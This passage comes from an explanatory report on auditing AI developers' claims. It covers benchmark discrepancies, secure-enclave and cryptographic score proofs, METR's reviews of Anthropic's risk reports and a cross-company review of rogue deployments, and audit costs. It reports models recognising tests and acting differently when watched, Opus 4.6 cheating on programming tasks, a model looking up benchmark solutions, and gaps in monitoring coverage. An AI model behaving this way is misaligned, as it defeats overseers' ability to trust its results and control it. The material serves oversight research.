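The best-known discrepancy concerns FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its unreleased o3 model had solved just over 25% of them. Fortune (2025) reported that earlier models had solved less than 2%. Crouse reported in *OpenAI's o3* (2025) that the released o3 solved about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025.

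OpenAI had used a set of 180 problems and Epoch AI a set of 290. At those sizes, the gap between their results is roughly four standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three other possible explanations: OpenAI may have used a better scaffold, given the model more computing power, or benefited from the different selection of problems.

The released o3 was also a different model from the December preview and had less computing power for each answer, as OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize. On ARC Prize's own puzzles, the preview had scored 76% at a low computing budget and 88% at a high one. The released model scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on medium. The preview had been trained on most of that puzzle set, so the drop does not isolate the effect of computing power, but it shows how far a released product could fall short of the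 announced system.

OpenAI's 25% may therefore have been accurate for the system it tested, but the announcement was a poor guide to what customers would get. OpenAI had also funded FrontierMath and had access to part of it, which gave outsiders reason to suspect that o3 had an unfair advantage. The discrepancy is weak evidence of that, because the changes in version and budget could explain it. Scores have since risen well above 25%. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on a corrected version of FrontierMath's hardest tier.

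### Two cases from 2026

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its V4 Pro model, so outsiders could run it without the company's help. CAISI matched DeepSeek's score of about 90% on GPQA Diamond, but in April 2026 it got 74% on SWE-bench Verified, where DeepSeek had reported 80.6%. CAISI later gave its SWE-bench result as 73.6%, with a standard error of 2.8 points. If DeepSeek's score had a standard error of 1.8 points, as a single run of 500 problems would imply, the gap is about 2.1 times the combined standard error.

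CAISI says its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompt, scaffold and limited budget. However, the set-up did not affect all models equally. CAISI's score for Claude Opus 4.6 was less than two points below the figure in DeepSeek's comparison. Epoch AI has found that scaffolds affect weaker models more, so CAISI's explanation is still plausible.

The choice of tests affected the overall verdict more than this gap did. On the tests in DeepSeek's report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as US models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, it was closer to one released eight months earlier. For example, V4 Pro scored 44% on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of translating programs into other programming languages, while Opus 4.6 scored 60%. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it could not drop the ones on which DeepSeek did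 well. But CAISI is a US agency comparing Chinese and American models, so it is not neutral, and outsiders cannot repeat its private tests.

The scaffold had a much larger effect on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the nonprofit's standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own memory features. The standard scaffold carried forward only the notes the model wrote. The other preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. OpenAI had noticed a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the memory features raised that model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

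Both of Astra's scores are accurate. The lower one is more useful for comparing models under equal conditions, and the higher one for judging what the model can do with its developer's tools. ARC Prize now reports the two scores separately and labels the scaffold.

### Telling a false score from a different test

| Possible cause of a gap | How an auditor can check |
|---|---|
| Different model version | Test the version the developer used |
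| Different prompt or scaffold | Repeat the test with the developer's |
| Larger computing budget | Raise the budget in steps and see whether the score approaches the developer's |
| Selective reporting | Ask for records of every run, including unpublished ones |
| False reporting | Recalculate the score from the original answers, and check which model produced them |

A developer can mislead people through selective reporting without inventing any results. If a model's score typically varies by 2 points from one run to the next, the best of 20 runs will be almost 4 points above its average score. If the developer publishes only that best score, a single re-run will usually fall short of it, even though the developer did achieve it once.

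A developer makes a false claim if it publishes one model's score as another's. In 2025, Meta denied reports that it had done this with Llama 4 by testing an internal version instead of the public one. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results.

Forlini's main subject is harder to classify. OpenAI changed several scores in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra after publishing it on September 3, 2026. Astra's reported hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) went from 4.2% to 2% and back. OpenAI also raised an older model's score on a hacking test from 5.5% to 11.5%, then considered reversing the change because the higher figure came from a setting customers could not buy. The company said results vary by a few points with the model version,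 scaffold and run, and that it had corrected the scores to give its best estimates. Some changes favoured its rival Anthropic, which makes deliberate manipulation less likely.

Outsiders could not judge whether the gap between 4.2% and 2% was within normal variation. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that OpenAI had not even published the number of questions in the hallucination test. With 200 questions per run, the gap would be about 1.3 standard errors, but with 1,000 it would be about 2.8.

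### What an exact repeat cannot show

An exact repeat reproduces any flaw in the original test. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*). It corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Before then, an auditor could have matched a developer's score while marking some right answers wrong.

A flaw in a test can also make a weak model look strong. The coding model IQuest-Coder beat much larger competitors on SWE-bench, but The Decoder reports that the test environment contained the later history of each software project, including the fixes. The model looked up the solutions. Anyone who reran the test in a copy of that environment would probably have confirmed the high score.

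In tests for dangerous abilities, the developer usually benefits from a low score. If the developer's scaffold discards information the model has gathered about a target, the model may fail at hacking tasks it could otherwise complete. An auditor who copies that scaffold will reproduce the failure, even though an attacker could build a better scaffold.

Models' ability to recognize tests is an even harder problem, because a re-run contains the same clues as the original. The two scores can agree even when neither reflects how the model normally behaves. In August 2026, the nonprofit lab Transluce reported that frontier models respond differently to the same task depending on who they believe is asking. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers and reasoned for longer when they believed they were talking to an AI company's employee.

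Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that this was no longer visible in newer models and that the field did not really know how to solve the problem. In 2025, METR had raised the same possibility about Claude Opus 4.

### New questions and other methods

Auditors can find some of these flaws with questions the developer has never seen. If a model scores 85% on a public test and 65% on new questions, it may have memorised public answers during training, or the new questions may be harder. Testing other models on both sets can help distinguish these explanations. If the others fall from 85% to 80%, greater difficulty probably accounts for about 5 points of the first model's 20-point drop, and memorisation may account for the other 15.

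Keeping questions secret is difficult because an auditor who tests a closed model normally has to send them to the developer's servers. The developer's service may be the most reliable way to run even an open model. Epoch AI ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on another company's servers to protect its questions, but so many requests failed that it scored the model on a random sample of 100 problems. ARC Prize calls one of its hidden sets "semi-private" because a few outside companies may have seen the tasks.

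Hidden questions also require outsiders to trust whoever wrote them. ARC Prize has set up a panel of academics in response, to audit its testing process. The audit matters because five AI developers sponsor ARC-AGI-3, so ARC Prize depends partly on money from companies whose scores it certifies.

Auditors can choose their own methods as well as new questions, as in the robustness assessments described earlier. They might build a stronger scaffold or ask specialists to spend a week on the task with the model's help. To study whether a model recognises tests, they can keep the task the same and change who appears to be asking, as Transluce did. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, recommends sampling a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that reviewing random samples of real use does not reveal new problems before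 they happen. The two approaches work best together, because auditors can use samples of real use to check whether a test was realistic and use tests to look for dangers that have not yet occurred.

### Proving a score with secure hardware

The secure enclaves described earlier can also prove which model earned a score. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe a protocol that relies on the enclave's memory being unreadable even to the computer's owner:

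1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the questions and the scoring program.
2. The enclave starts from published software and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a statement that identifies the software and the key.
3. The developer and the auditor check this signature, then encrypt the model and the test so that only the enclave can open them.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall score.
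5. The hardware signs a second statement that links the score to digital fingerprints, or "hashes", of the model, questions and scoring program. Changing any of them would change its hash.
6. The enclave publishes this statement in a public log.

A customer can later use the model through another enclave, which checks that the model's hash matches the log and attaches a signed statement to each answer. This lets customers confirm that they are getting the version that was scored, which an ordinary re-run does not.

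Schnabl and colleagues tested the protocol with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks:

| | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Ordinary processor | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| Graphics processor | $0.12 | 202 |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor. Compared with the graphics processors that AI companies normally use, it cost about 48 times as much and was about 110 times slower. At these speeds, a 500,000-token test would take about three days in the enclave and 41 minutes on a graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics processors with built-in security could reduce the extra cost to about five times.

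The researchers also had to compress the model to fit it in the enclave's limited memory. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the original. The protocol can prove that a compressed model came from a particular original, but not that the two behave alike. A proof about the compressed model could therefore understate what the original can do.

Both sides also have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack such systems. Running the test on several manufacturers' hardware would make the score harder to forge, but breaking one enclave would be enough to leak the model.

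### Proving a score with cryptography

A cryptographic proof replaces trust in a chip with mathematics. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes one for a language model's results on a given set of texts. It is a "zero-knowledge" proof, which means that the auditor learns that the claim is true and nothing else about the model's weights. The steps are:

1. The developer publishes a commitment, a kind of sealed fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them.
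2. The developer and the auditor fix the model's architecture, the texts and the measure, such as how well the model predicts the next word.
3. The developer runs the model, states the result and generates a proof that the committed weights produced it.
4. The auditor checks the proof without rerunning the model.

If the result is false, the developer should have almost no chance of producing a proof that passes. The auditor should receive the commitment before revealing the texts, or the developer could train the model on them before making the commitment.

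Checking a calculation can take much less work than repeating it. For example, multiplying two tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, with 1,000 rows and columns each, takes a billion multiplications by the usual method. To check a claimed answer *C*, an auditor can pick a random list of 1,000 numbers, *r*, and test whether *A*(*Br*) equals *Cr*. This takes about three million multiplications, and a wrong answer will almost always fail. Most of a language model's work consists of such multiplications. Cryptographic proofs build on related ideas and also hide the numbers.

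Producing a cryptographic proof still takes the developer a great deal of computation. Schnabl and colleagues describe such proofs as orders of magnitude slower than their enclave method. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applies a proof system to DeepSeek-V3, a very large model, so size alone does not rule the method out. But the paper describes the process as computationally intensive on ordinary processors and estimates that graphics processors could speed it up by several orders of magnitude. For now, secure hardware is the more practical choice for a long benchmark.

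Neither kind of proof can show that a test was good. An enclave would have certified IQuest-Coder's score even though the model had looked up some of the solutions. A developer could also obtain valid proofs for 20 runs and publish only the best result, unless the rules require each run to be registered before it starts. A model that recognises a test can behave just as cautiously inside an enclave as outside one.

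## Expert review of a developer's risk report

A developer's conclusion that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe is a judgement, which cannot be rerun like a benchmark. An outside expert has to examine the argument behind it, as a referee does with a scientific paper.

### How to review an argument

The work has five steps:

1. Restate the argument as a short series of claims, and ask the developer to confirm that this is what it means.
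2. List the assumptions, including unstated ones, and find those on which the conclusion depends most.
3. Test each claim against the evidence the developer has supplied for it.
4. Look for missing evidence. If the claim were false, what would somebody probably have noticed, and has anyone looked?
5. Decide whether the conclusion follows from the evidence and, separately, whether it is likely to be true.

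A reviewer may know from other evidence that a model is harmless and still think the developer's argument fails to show it. The developer will probably use the same kind of argument for its next model, and by then the reviewer may have no other evidence.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) grades each major claim on whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR agrees with it. METR calls a problem "critical", the worst grade, only if it makes METR significantly disagree with the main conclusion. This partly blurs the distinction between whether an argument supports its conclusion and whether the conclusion is true, because METR won't grade a serious gap in the argument as critical if its own evidence fills the gap.

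Finding the assumptions that matter is difficult when they depend on one another. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), went through the company's August report claim by claim. Anthropic divides the risk from misaligned models into three sources: misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour broadly, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. For each source, the expected harm is:

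expected harm = p × h × u

Here *p* is the probability that the misalignment exists, *h* is the harm it would do if nothing stopped it, and *u* is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Mowshowitz accepts the formula as true by definition but disputes Anthropic's claim that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to limit catastrophic harm from broad, unknown misalignment. He argues that misalignment that broad could stay unknown only if detection had failed, in which case the company is unlikely to have limited the harm.

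Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is good at hiding what it does. If it is, there is a 20% chance that it has undetected misalignment, and safeguards would miss 80% of the harm. If it isn't, the figures are 1% and 10%. On average, *p* is 2.9% and safeguards miss 17% of the harm, so a careless reviewer would multiply the two and get 0.5% of *h*. The correct answer is (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8) + (0.9 × 0.01 × 0.1), or 1.7% of *h*, more than three times as much. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if its models had strong covert abilities, so a reviewer with little time should start with those abilities.

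### The March 2026 sabotage review

Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 followed the 2025 pilot and covered eight ways sabotage could lead to catastrophe. METR received the unredacted text, a draft of the company's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it had two main objections.

One concerned the tests for misalignment. Anthropic's case had four general claims:

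- Its training was unlikely to give the model dangerous, coherent goals.
- Its alignment assessment had found no evidence of such goals.
- The model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment.
- The model's limited ability to reason secretly and carry out long plans, together with monitoring and security, made ambitious sabotage very difficult.

METR agreed with all of these except the claim about hiding goals, which it was uncertain about. Much of the assessment's value depends on that claim, because a test that finds no bad goals is weak evidence if the model can conceal them.

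METR suspected that Opus 4.6 could recognise artificial test scenarios. It also listed examples of misbehaviour, including some that the assessment had missed. In its own programming tests, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 had cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, although it had not checked the two models in identical ways. None of this misbehaviour was close to sabotage, but METR reasoned that an assessment that missed minor faults might have missed worse ones. It therefore only "mostly" agreed with Anthropic about three of the eight routes, where Anthropic's argument relied on the assessment: subtle underperformance on safety research, poisoning the training data of future models, and sabotage of government decisions.

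The other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and reported that none of them believed better tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that three of the 16 had at first thought this likely and two had thought it already possible. Anthropic reported that these five changed their answers after it contacted them. METR did not know enough about these conversations to judge whether the employees had felt pressure, and classed this as a minor problem.

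The private correspondence was valuable even when it left questions open. Anthropic disclosed that an experiment testing how well the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological flaws and had probably overstated the model's ability. After this disclosure, METR was slightly less concerned about that result but expected more uncaught errors in the other experiments. Anthropic also revised its report after seeing METR's first draft, which allowed METR to drop two significant and six minor criticisms.

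METR recommended increasing monitoring coverage of Claude Code, the tool many Anthropic staff use to access the model, from 10% to nearly 100%. If 10% of sessions were monitored at random, even a perfect monitor would have a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of missing every one of ten harmful sessions.

METR also wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. In August, Anthropic found the January break-in that its first transcript search had missed, which involved an early version of the same model. The break-in was far from a catastrophe, so METR's conclusion can still be right. But neither Anthropic nor METR knew about it in March, and a lack of known incidents is weak evidence if the search for them was not thorough.

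### The missing survey answer

The same survey came up again in May, in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The review covered Anthropic's February 2026 report, which argued that Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Automated research could be dangerous if it sped up AI progress beyond people's ability to control it or made weapons easier to develop.

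Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research because it could not easily do the work of the company's entry-level researchers. It also considered the risk low in other fields, because AI research was a good early indicator for them. The survey was the main evidence because the model had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work.

METR graded the main steps as follows:

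| Claim | Reasoning | METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant problems | Agrees |
| This is enough to consider the risk from automated research low for now | Significant problems | Uncertain |
| The risk of such a catastrophe is very low | Significant problems | Agrees |
| The risk would also be very low if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Agrees |

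METR therefore accepted Anthropic's premise and its conclusion but doubted that the conclusion followed from the premise. AI systems might write all the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people only chose the direction of research. That would not be full automation, but it could still speed up progress enormously.

METR also thought AI research was probably a good early indicator for other fields, but Anthropic had given no explicit argument for this. METR had not investigated the point in depth because it lacked expertise in areas such as weapons and cybersecurity.

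The survey had several faults. The most reassuring answer staff could choose was that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold within three months, with "unlikely" defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen employees who each put the chance at 40% would all have chosen that answer. Staff also read in the survey's title and opening line that it would help decide whether stricter safeguards were necessary, and the table with the key question covered abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR was also sceptical that people can judge AI's effect on their own work, because of its earlier experiments on programmers' productivity.

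Anthropic had followed up only with employees whose answers implied a higher risk. This can bias a result even without any pressure. If a fifth of all respondents had misread the question, about one of the five worrying answers and two of the eleven reassuring ones would be mistaken. Checking only the worrying answers would correct one mistake and leave the other two.

For this review, METR received details of the follow-up that it didn't have in March. It learned that one of the five employees had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and had counted the missing answer as a negative one. METR considered this a significant problem with how the company had presented its evidence. An accurate summary would have reported that fifteen employees put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and that one answer was missing.

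One answer hardly changes the statistics, but this one came from one of the few people who had initially seemed worried. METR needed two reviews to find the error, even though the survey covered only 16 people and METR already distrusted its results. A reviewer with a single chance to ask questions would probably have missed it.

On April 27, about seven weeks after starting, METR sent Anthropic two versions of its review. One assessed the report as it stood. The other assumed that Anthropic would revise the report to make clear that one respondent had never directly answered, so METR removed that criticism and a minor one. The correction did not address the survey's wording, answer options or small size. Anthropic's August report used an updated threshold for automated AI research and estimated how much AI was accelerating the company's work, which comes closer to METR's concern about partial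 automation.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the February report's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model doing so. That evidence was available in May, but much of it did not exist when Anthropic released the model. A company's decision to release a model can turn out well even if its reasons were inadequate at the time, and a review that reports only agreement would not show this.

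### A review across four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. It examined whether the AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", METR's term for a group of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models as of February and March, including their raw chains of thought. It also answered questions about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR combined this with its own tests, public research and the results of a staff member's attacks on Anthropic's monitoring. It organised the evidence as an investigator might organise a criminal case:

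- Means: what harmful actions could the agents take?
- Motive: might they attempt any?
- Opportunity: could an attempt succeed, given the company's safeguards?

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against efforts to detect and stop them. METR expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

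A review across companies can check assumptions that no single developer can. In March, METR had objected that Anthropic's case depended on the unstated assumption that no other major AI developer used Claude on a large scale with weaker safeguards than Anthropic's own. Anthropic can't inspect another company's safeguards, but a reviewer working inside both companies could. The exercise was also scheduled by date instead of by product launch, so it could include models that are never released to customers. Anthropic's August report described one such model, which the company intended only for internal use and Mowshowitz thought was probably the best in the world.

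But the pilot gave readers little help in comparing the companies. METR tried not to invite comparisons of their abilities or safety, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It let any company leave silently until that company had approved the use of its non-public information, so readers can't know whether another developer began the process and left when it saw the findings. Companies with something to hide have the most reason to leave, so the four that stayed may look better than the industry overall. METR stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that its need for good relationships with companies had affected the pilot's design.

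Such a review can also lead to direct tests of the safeguards companies describe. Later in 2026, outsiders tested OpenAI's internal monitoring and found gaps, and OpenAI then widened it.

### When agreement depends on what models cannot do

METR still agreed with Anthropic in the autumn but continued to have doubts about the evidence. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. They had only the company's internal version and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication but removed nothing.

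The reviewers' best guess was that the risk from misalignment had been low in July, as Anthropic claimed. They attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

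The models' limited ability had also been important in the earlier reviews. It was the whole basis of the February argument about automated research, and the reason METR thought rogue deployments would not be robust. Limited ability is a good reason to believe that an existing model is safe, but that reason weakens with each more capable model, even if the company's safeguards stay the same. If the chance that a model could carry out a catastrophic plan rises from 2% to 50% and nothing else changes, the risk becomes 25 times as large.

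It is also getting harder to establish what a model can't do. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released in June, METR (2026) gave it 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound on its abilities. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not set the bound. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because of past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

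The November dispute over whether Anthropic's models had crossed its early warning threshold fits this pattern. METR thought it plausible that they had. As the margin below such thresholds disappears, a developer will need to show that its models have no harmful goals or that its safeguards would stop them. Reviewers have found those claims the least well supported.

### One organisation and its blind spots

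METR wrote most of the detailed outside reviews of frontier risk reports, so its weaknesses affect much of what the public knows. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR, and METR is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards that apply to accountants.

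People also move between Anthropic and METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) announced in September that he would soon join METR. He left Anthropic because he believed AI companies were imposing an unprecedented risk on society, so he may well be a stricter reviewer than most, and he knows how Anthropic works. But he learned to think about AI safety partly at Anthropic, whose thinking METR reviews.

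Gyges is right that METR has no independent power over Anthropic. His claim that the two are too close is harder to assess. METR found the missing survey answer, twice called a report's evidence inadequate and disputed a threshold, which a captured reviewer would have had little reason to do. Yet it accepted the developer's overall conclusion about risk in the 2025 pilot and in all four of its 2026 reviews of Anthropic's reports. A strict reviewer would have done the same if the risk was low each time, so these reviews can't show whether METR would recognise a high risk.

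Even an honest reviewer can share the developer's mistakes. Both METR and Anthropic use tests that models may recognise, and both read what models write about their own reasoning. Cotra points out that it is hard to tell whether a model that does well on an alignment benchmark has just been trained to game the test. A reviewer who trusts the same benchmark will repeat the developer's error. Anthropic's August report includes a review of the misalignment section by Claude, which Mowshowitz says raised a useful concern. But Anthropic trained Claude, so Claude may miss the problems the company most needs to find.

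Shared blind spots greatly reduce the value of extra reviewers. If *s* is the share of serious flaws that every reviewer of a certain background would overlook, and *m* is the chance that one of them misses any other flaw, then the share of flaws that *n* reviewers all miss is:

s + (1 − s) × mⁿ

Suppose each reviewer misses 40% of serious flaws. If their mistakes are independent, three reviewers together miss 6.4%. But if 30% of flaws are ones that none of them can detect, each reviewer misses one in seven of the rest. Three reviewers together then miss 30.2%, and a hundred would still miss 30%. Adding a reviewer with a different background helps more than adding many similar ones.

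Events have not shown whose judgement was best either, and may not for a long time. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1% and another at 5%. A year without a catastrophe is only about 4% more likely if the first expert is right (0.99 ÷ 0.95). It would take about 56 such years in a row to favour the first expert by ten to one, and the models would have changed completely long before then.

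### Recording several views separately

A developer could give several reviewers the same evidence and ask each to write down a conclusion before seeing the internal review or the other reviewers' conclusions. Each would list the assumptions that matter most, estimate the risk as a range, and state what evidence would change their mind. They could then meet to discuss their conclusions and revise them. Publishing their answers from before and after the meeting would show readers how much of the final agreement existed before the discussion.

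Discussion among reviewers is useful because one may have noticed a document that the others overlooked, but it can also make a confident or senior person's mistake look like a consensus. The drafts of Anthropic's internal reviews that METR read could have had the same effect.

The reviewers should have different expertise. A specialist in survey design would probably have objected at once to a form whose lowest answer was "below 50%". METR did not feel qualified to test the assumption that AI research gives early warning of dangerous abilities in biology, but a biologist could have done so. In October, Anthropic named Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio as further evaluators, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. This widens the range of expertise, but it provides a second opinion only if at least two evaluators examine the same claim.

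An average can hide why reviewers disagree. If three reviewers put a risk at 1%, 2% and 20%, the mean is about 8% and the median is 2%, but a reader mainly needs to know why one of them said 20%. That reviewer may have seen a danger the others missed, misunderstood a safeguard, or counted a wider range of harms. Mowshowitz, for example, objected that Anthropic's analysis of misalignment focused on deliberate harm, and argued that much of the damage in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident was a by-product of agents pursuing other goals. A reviewer could confirm every claim in Anthropic's report and still miss a danger that the report had excluded from its scope.

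Some disagreements are about words. Two experts who both expect a 1% chance of catastrophe might describe it differently, one as "low" and the other as intolerable. Developers can prevent such disagreements by stating what range of probabilities a word covers and what result would contradict their claim. METR complained in March that Anthropic had never specified how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would be incompatible with its conclusion that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous goals.

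Reviewers can also make predictions that can be checked within months. They might estimate the chance that the next model will complete a particular research task, or that a wider search of transcripts will reveal another break-in. A common way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the event happens, an expert who gave it an 80% chance scores 0.04, and one who gave it a 20% chance scores 0.64. A record of these scores would give readers some basis for deciding which reviewer to trust when reviewers disagree, although someone who forecasts break-ins well may still misjudge catastrophes.

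## What extra checking costs and what it is worth

Another reviewer or a repeated test may find an error that everyone else missed, but extra checking also costs money, can delay a release and takes up the time of specialists who could be checking something else.

### Fees, computing and staff

Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an audit at the lowest of their four assurance levels would cost $300,000 to $600,000. An audit at the next level would cost $1 million or more, and one at the top two levels, where auditors need continuous access, would cost several million dollars a year. Automation could reduce these costs, but auditors may spend the savings on more computing power as the stakes rise.

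A leading developer could easily pay such fees. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in a securities filing. A $1 million audit would cost about 0.006% of that.

Computing can cost as much as labor. The three Hugging Face investigators took no fee from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of its computing credits, Wijk and colleagues estimate. That equals the estimated price of an entire level 1 audit, and is about $300 for each transcript the investigators reviewed. Without free credits, a small nonprofit might have had to leave most of the transcripts unread.

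Repeating a benchmark is much cheaper. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, list what it cost in June 2026 to run Claude 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro once through each of five tests for AI agents:

| Test | Cheapest of the three models | Most expensive of the three |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multimodal | $641 (Gemini) | $2,270 (Claude) |
| GAIA | $122 (GPT) | $1,305 (Claude) |
| SWE-bench Verified | $715 (Claude) | $935 (Gemini) |
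| SWT-bench | $460 (GPT) | $810 (Gemini) |
| Commit0 | $64 (Gemini) | $674 (Claude) |

Running all five tests once on Claude 5 cost about $5,700. Eight runs would cost about $46,000, a modest part of an audit's budget. Comparing many models can cost outsiders far more. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) reports spending about $40,000 to run nine models on nine benchmarks. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) calculates that running everything eight times would raise this to about $320,000. Claims about reliability require repeated runs. The article cites a case in which performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed eight times in a row.

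The developer's choices also affect how much the auditor pays, because repeating a test exactly requires the same scaffold and computing budget. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), the cost per task on one benchmark ranged from $0.08 to $32, depending on the model and scaffold. Higher spending does not reliably raise scores. On a web-browsing test, one agent scored 40% at a cost of $1,577 and another scored 42% for $171. *The Price of Progress* (2025) warns that rising costs strain small academic groups, which are among the few checkers with no ties to developers.

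Auditors can save some of this money by stopping runs early. Shi and colleagues trained a program on other agents' past runs to predict whether an agent would succeed. On SWE-bench Verified, it stopped about 35% of runs early, predicted their outcomes with 95% accuracy and saved 26% of the steps. This changed agents' scores by an average of 1.1 percentage points. That is accurate enough for rough screening, but an auditor investigating a two-point discrepancy should let the runs finish.

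Sharing full results could save more. At present a developer, an academic group and an auditor may all pay to run the same model on the same test. If the developer published the model's answers to every question, the others could rescore them almost for free and spend their money on new questions. They would still need to rerun a sample to confirm that the answers came from that model.

Public bodies would mainly need staff. Stein and colleagues based their estimate of hundreds of people partly on other US regulators. They scaled those regulators' audit teams to an AI industry with $25 billion in revenue, which gave 100 to 200 people at the staffing rate for medical devices, 600 to 900 at the rate for aviation, and 1,250 to 2,000 at the rate for nuclear cybersecurity. They call these figures rough, and revenue is a poor guide to the work involved. Anthropic alone took in about two-thirds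 of that $25 billion in a single quarter of 2026, but the number of models that need an audit may not have grown as fast.

The paper also estimates the work each task would take. Collecting the evidence for part of a governance audit might take one to three people two to eight weeks. If 10 to 100 people spent a month searching for dangerous behaviour, their pay alone would come to between $125,000 and $1.5 million, at the paper's listed salaries of $150,000 to $182,000 for deep-learning engineers.

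### Delay, scarce experts and leaks

For a large developer, a delayed launch can cost far more than the audit. Suppose a new model would raise Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by 5%. Each week's delay would then postpone about $65 million in sales, so a four-week test that began only when the model was ready would postpone about $260 million. Some customers would buy later, and sales are not profit, but the loss would still be far larger than a $1 million audit fee. Auditors can shorten the delay by examining records and safeguards during training and leaving only the tests that need the final model until the end. Each developer would also lose fewer customers if a rule made all of them wait than if it waited alone.

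Experts who can test frontier models are scarce, so each audit takes them away from other checks. If specialised nonprofits and government institutes have 300 such people, a month-long test with 100 of them occupies a third of the available staff, who could have found errors elsewhere. An audit can therefore be affordable for the developer and still be a poor use of the auditors' time.

Each person with access to secrets also adds some risk of a leak. If an audit creates a 0.1% chance of losing a training method worth $1 billion to the developer, it adds $1 million to the expected cost. Leaked test questions can end up in a model's training data and spoil the test for everybody. Limiting access to what is needed to check the claim reduces these risks, and in the lie-detection experiment by Goyal and colleagues it would have reduced accuracy only slightly.

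### The value of a check

A check prevents harm only if there is an error, the check finds it and somebody acts on the finding. Its gross value, before subtracting its cost, is:

V = p × d × L

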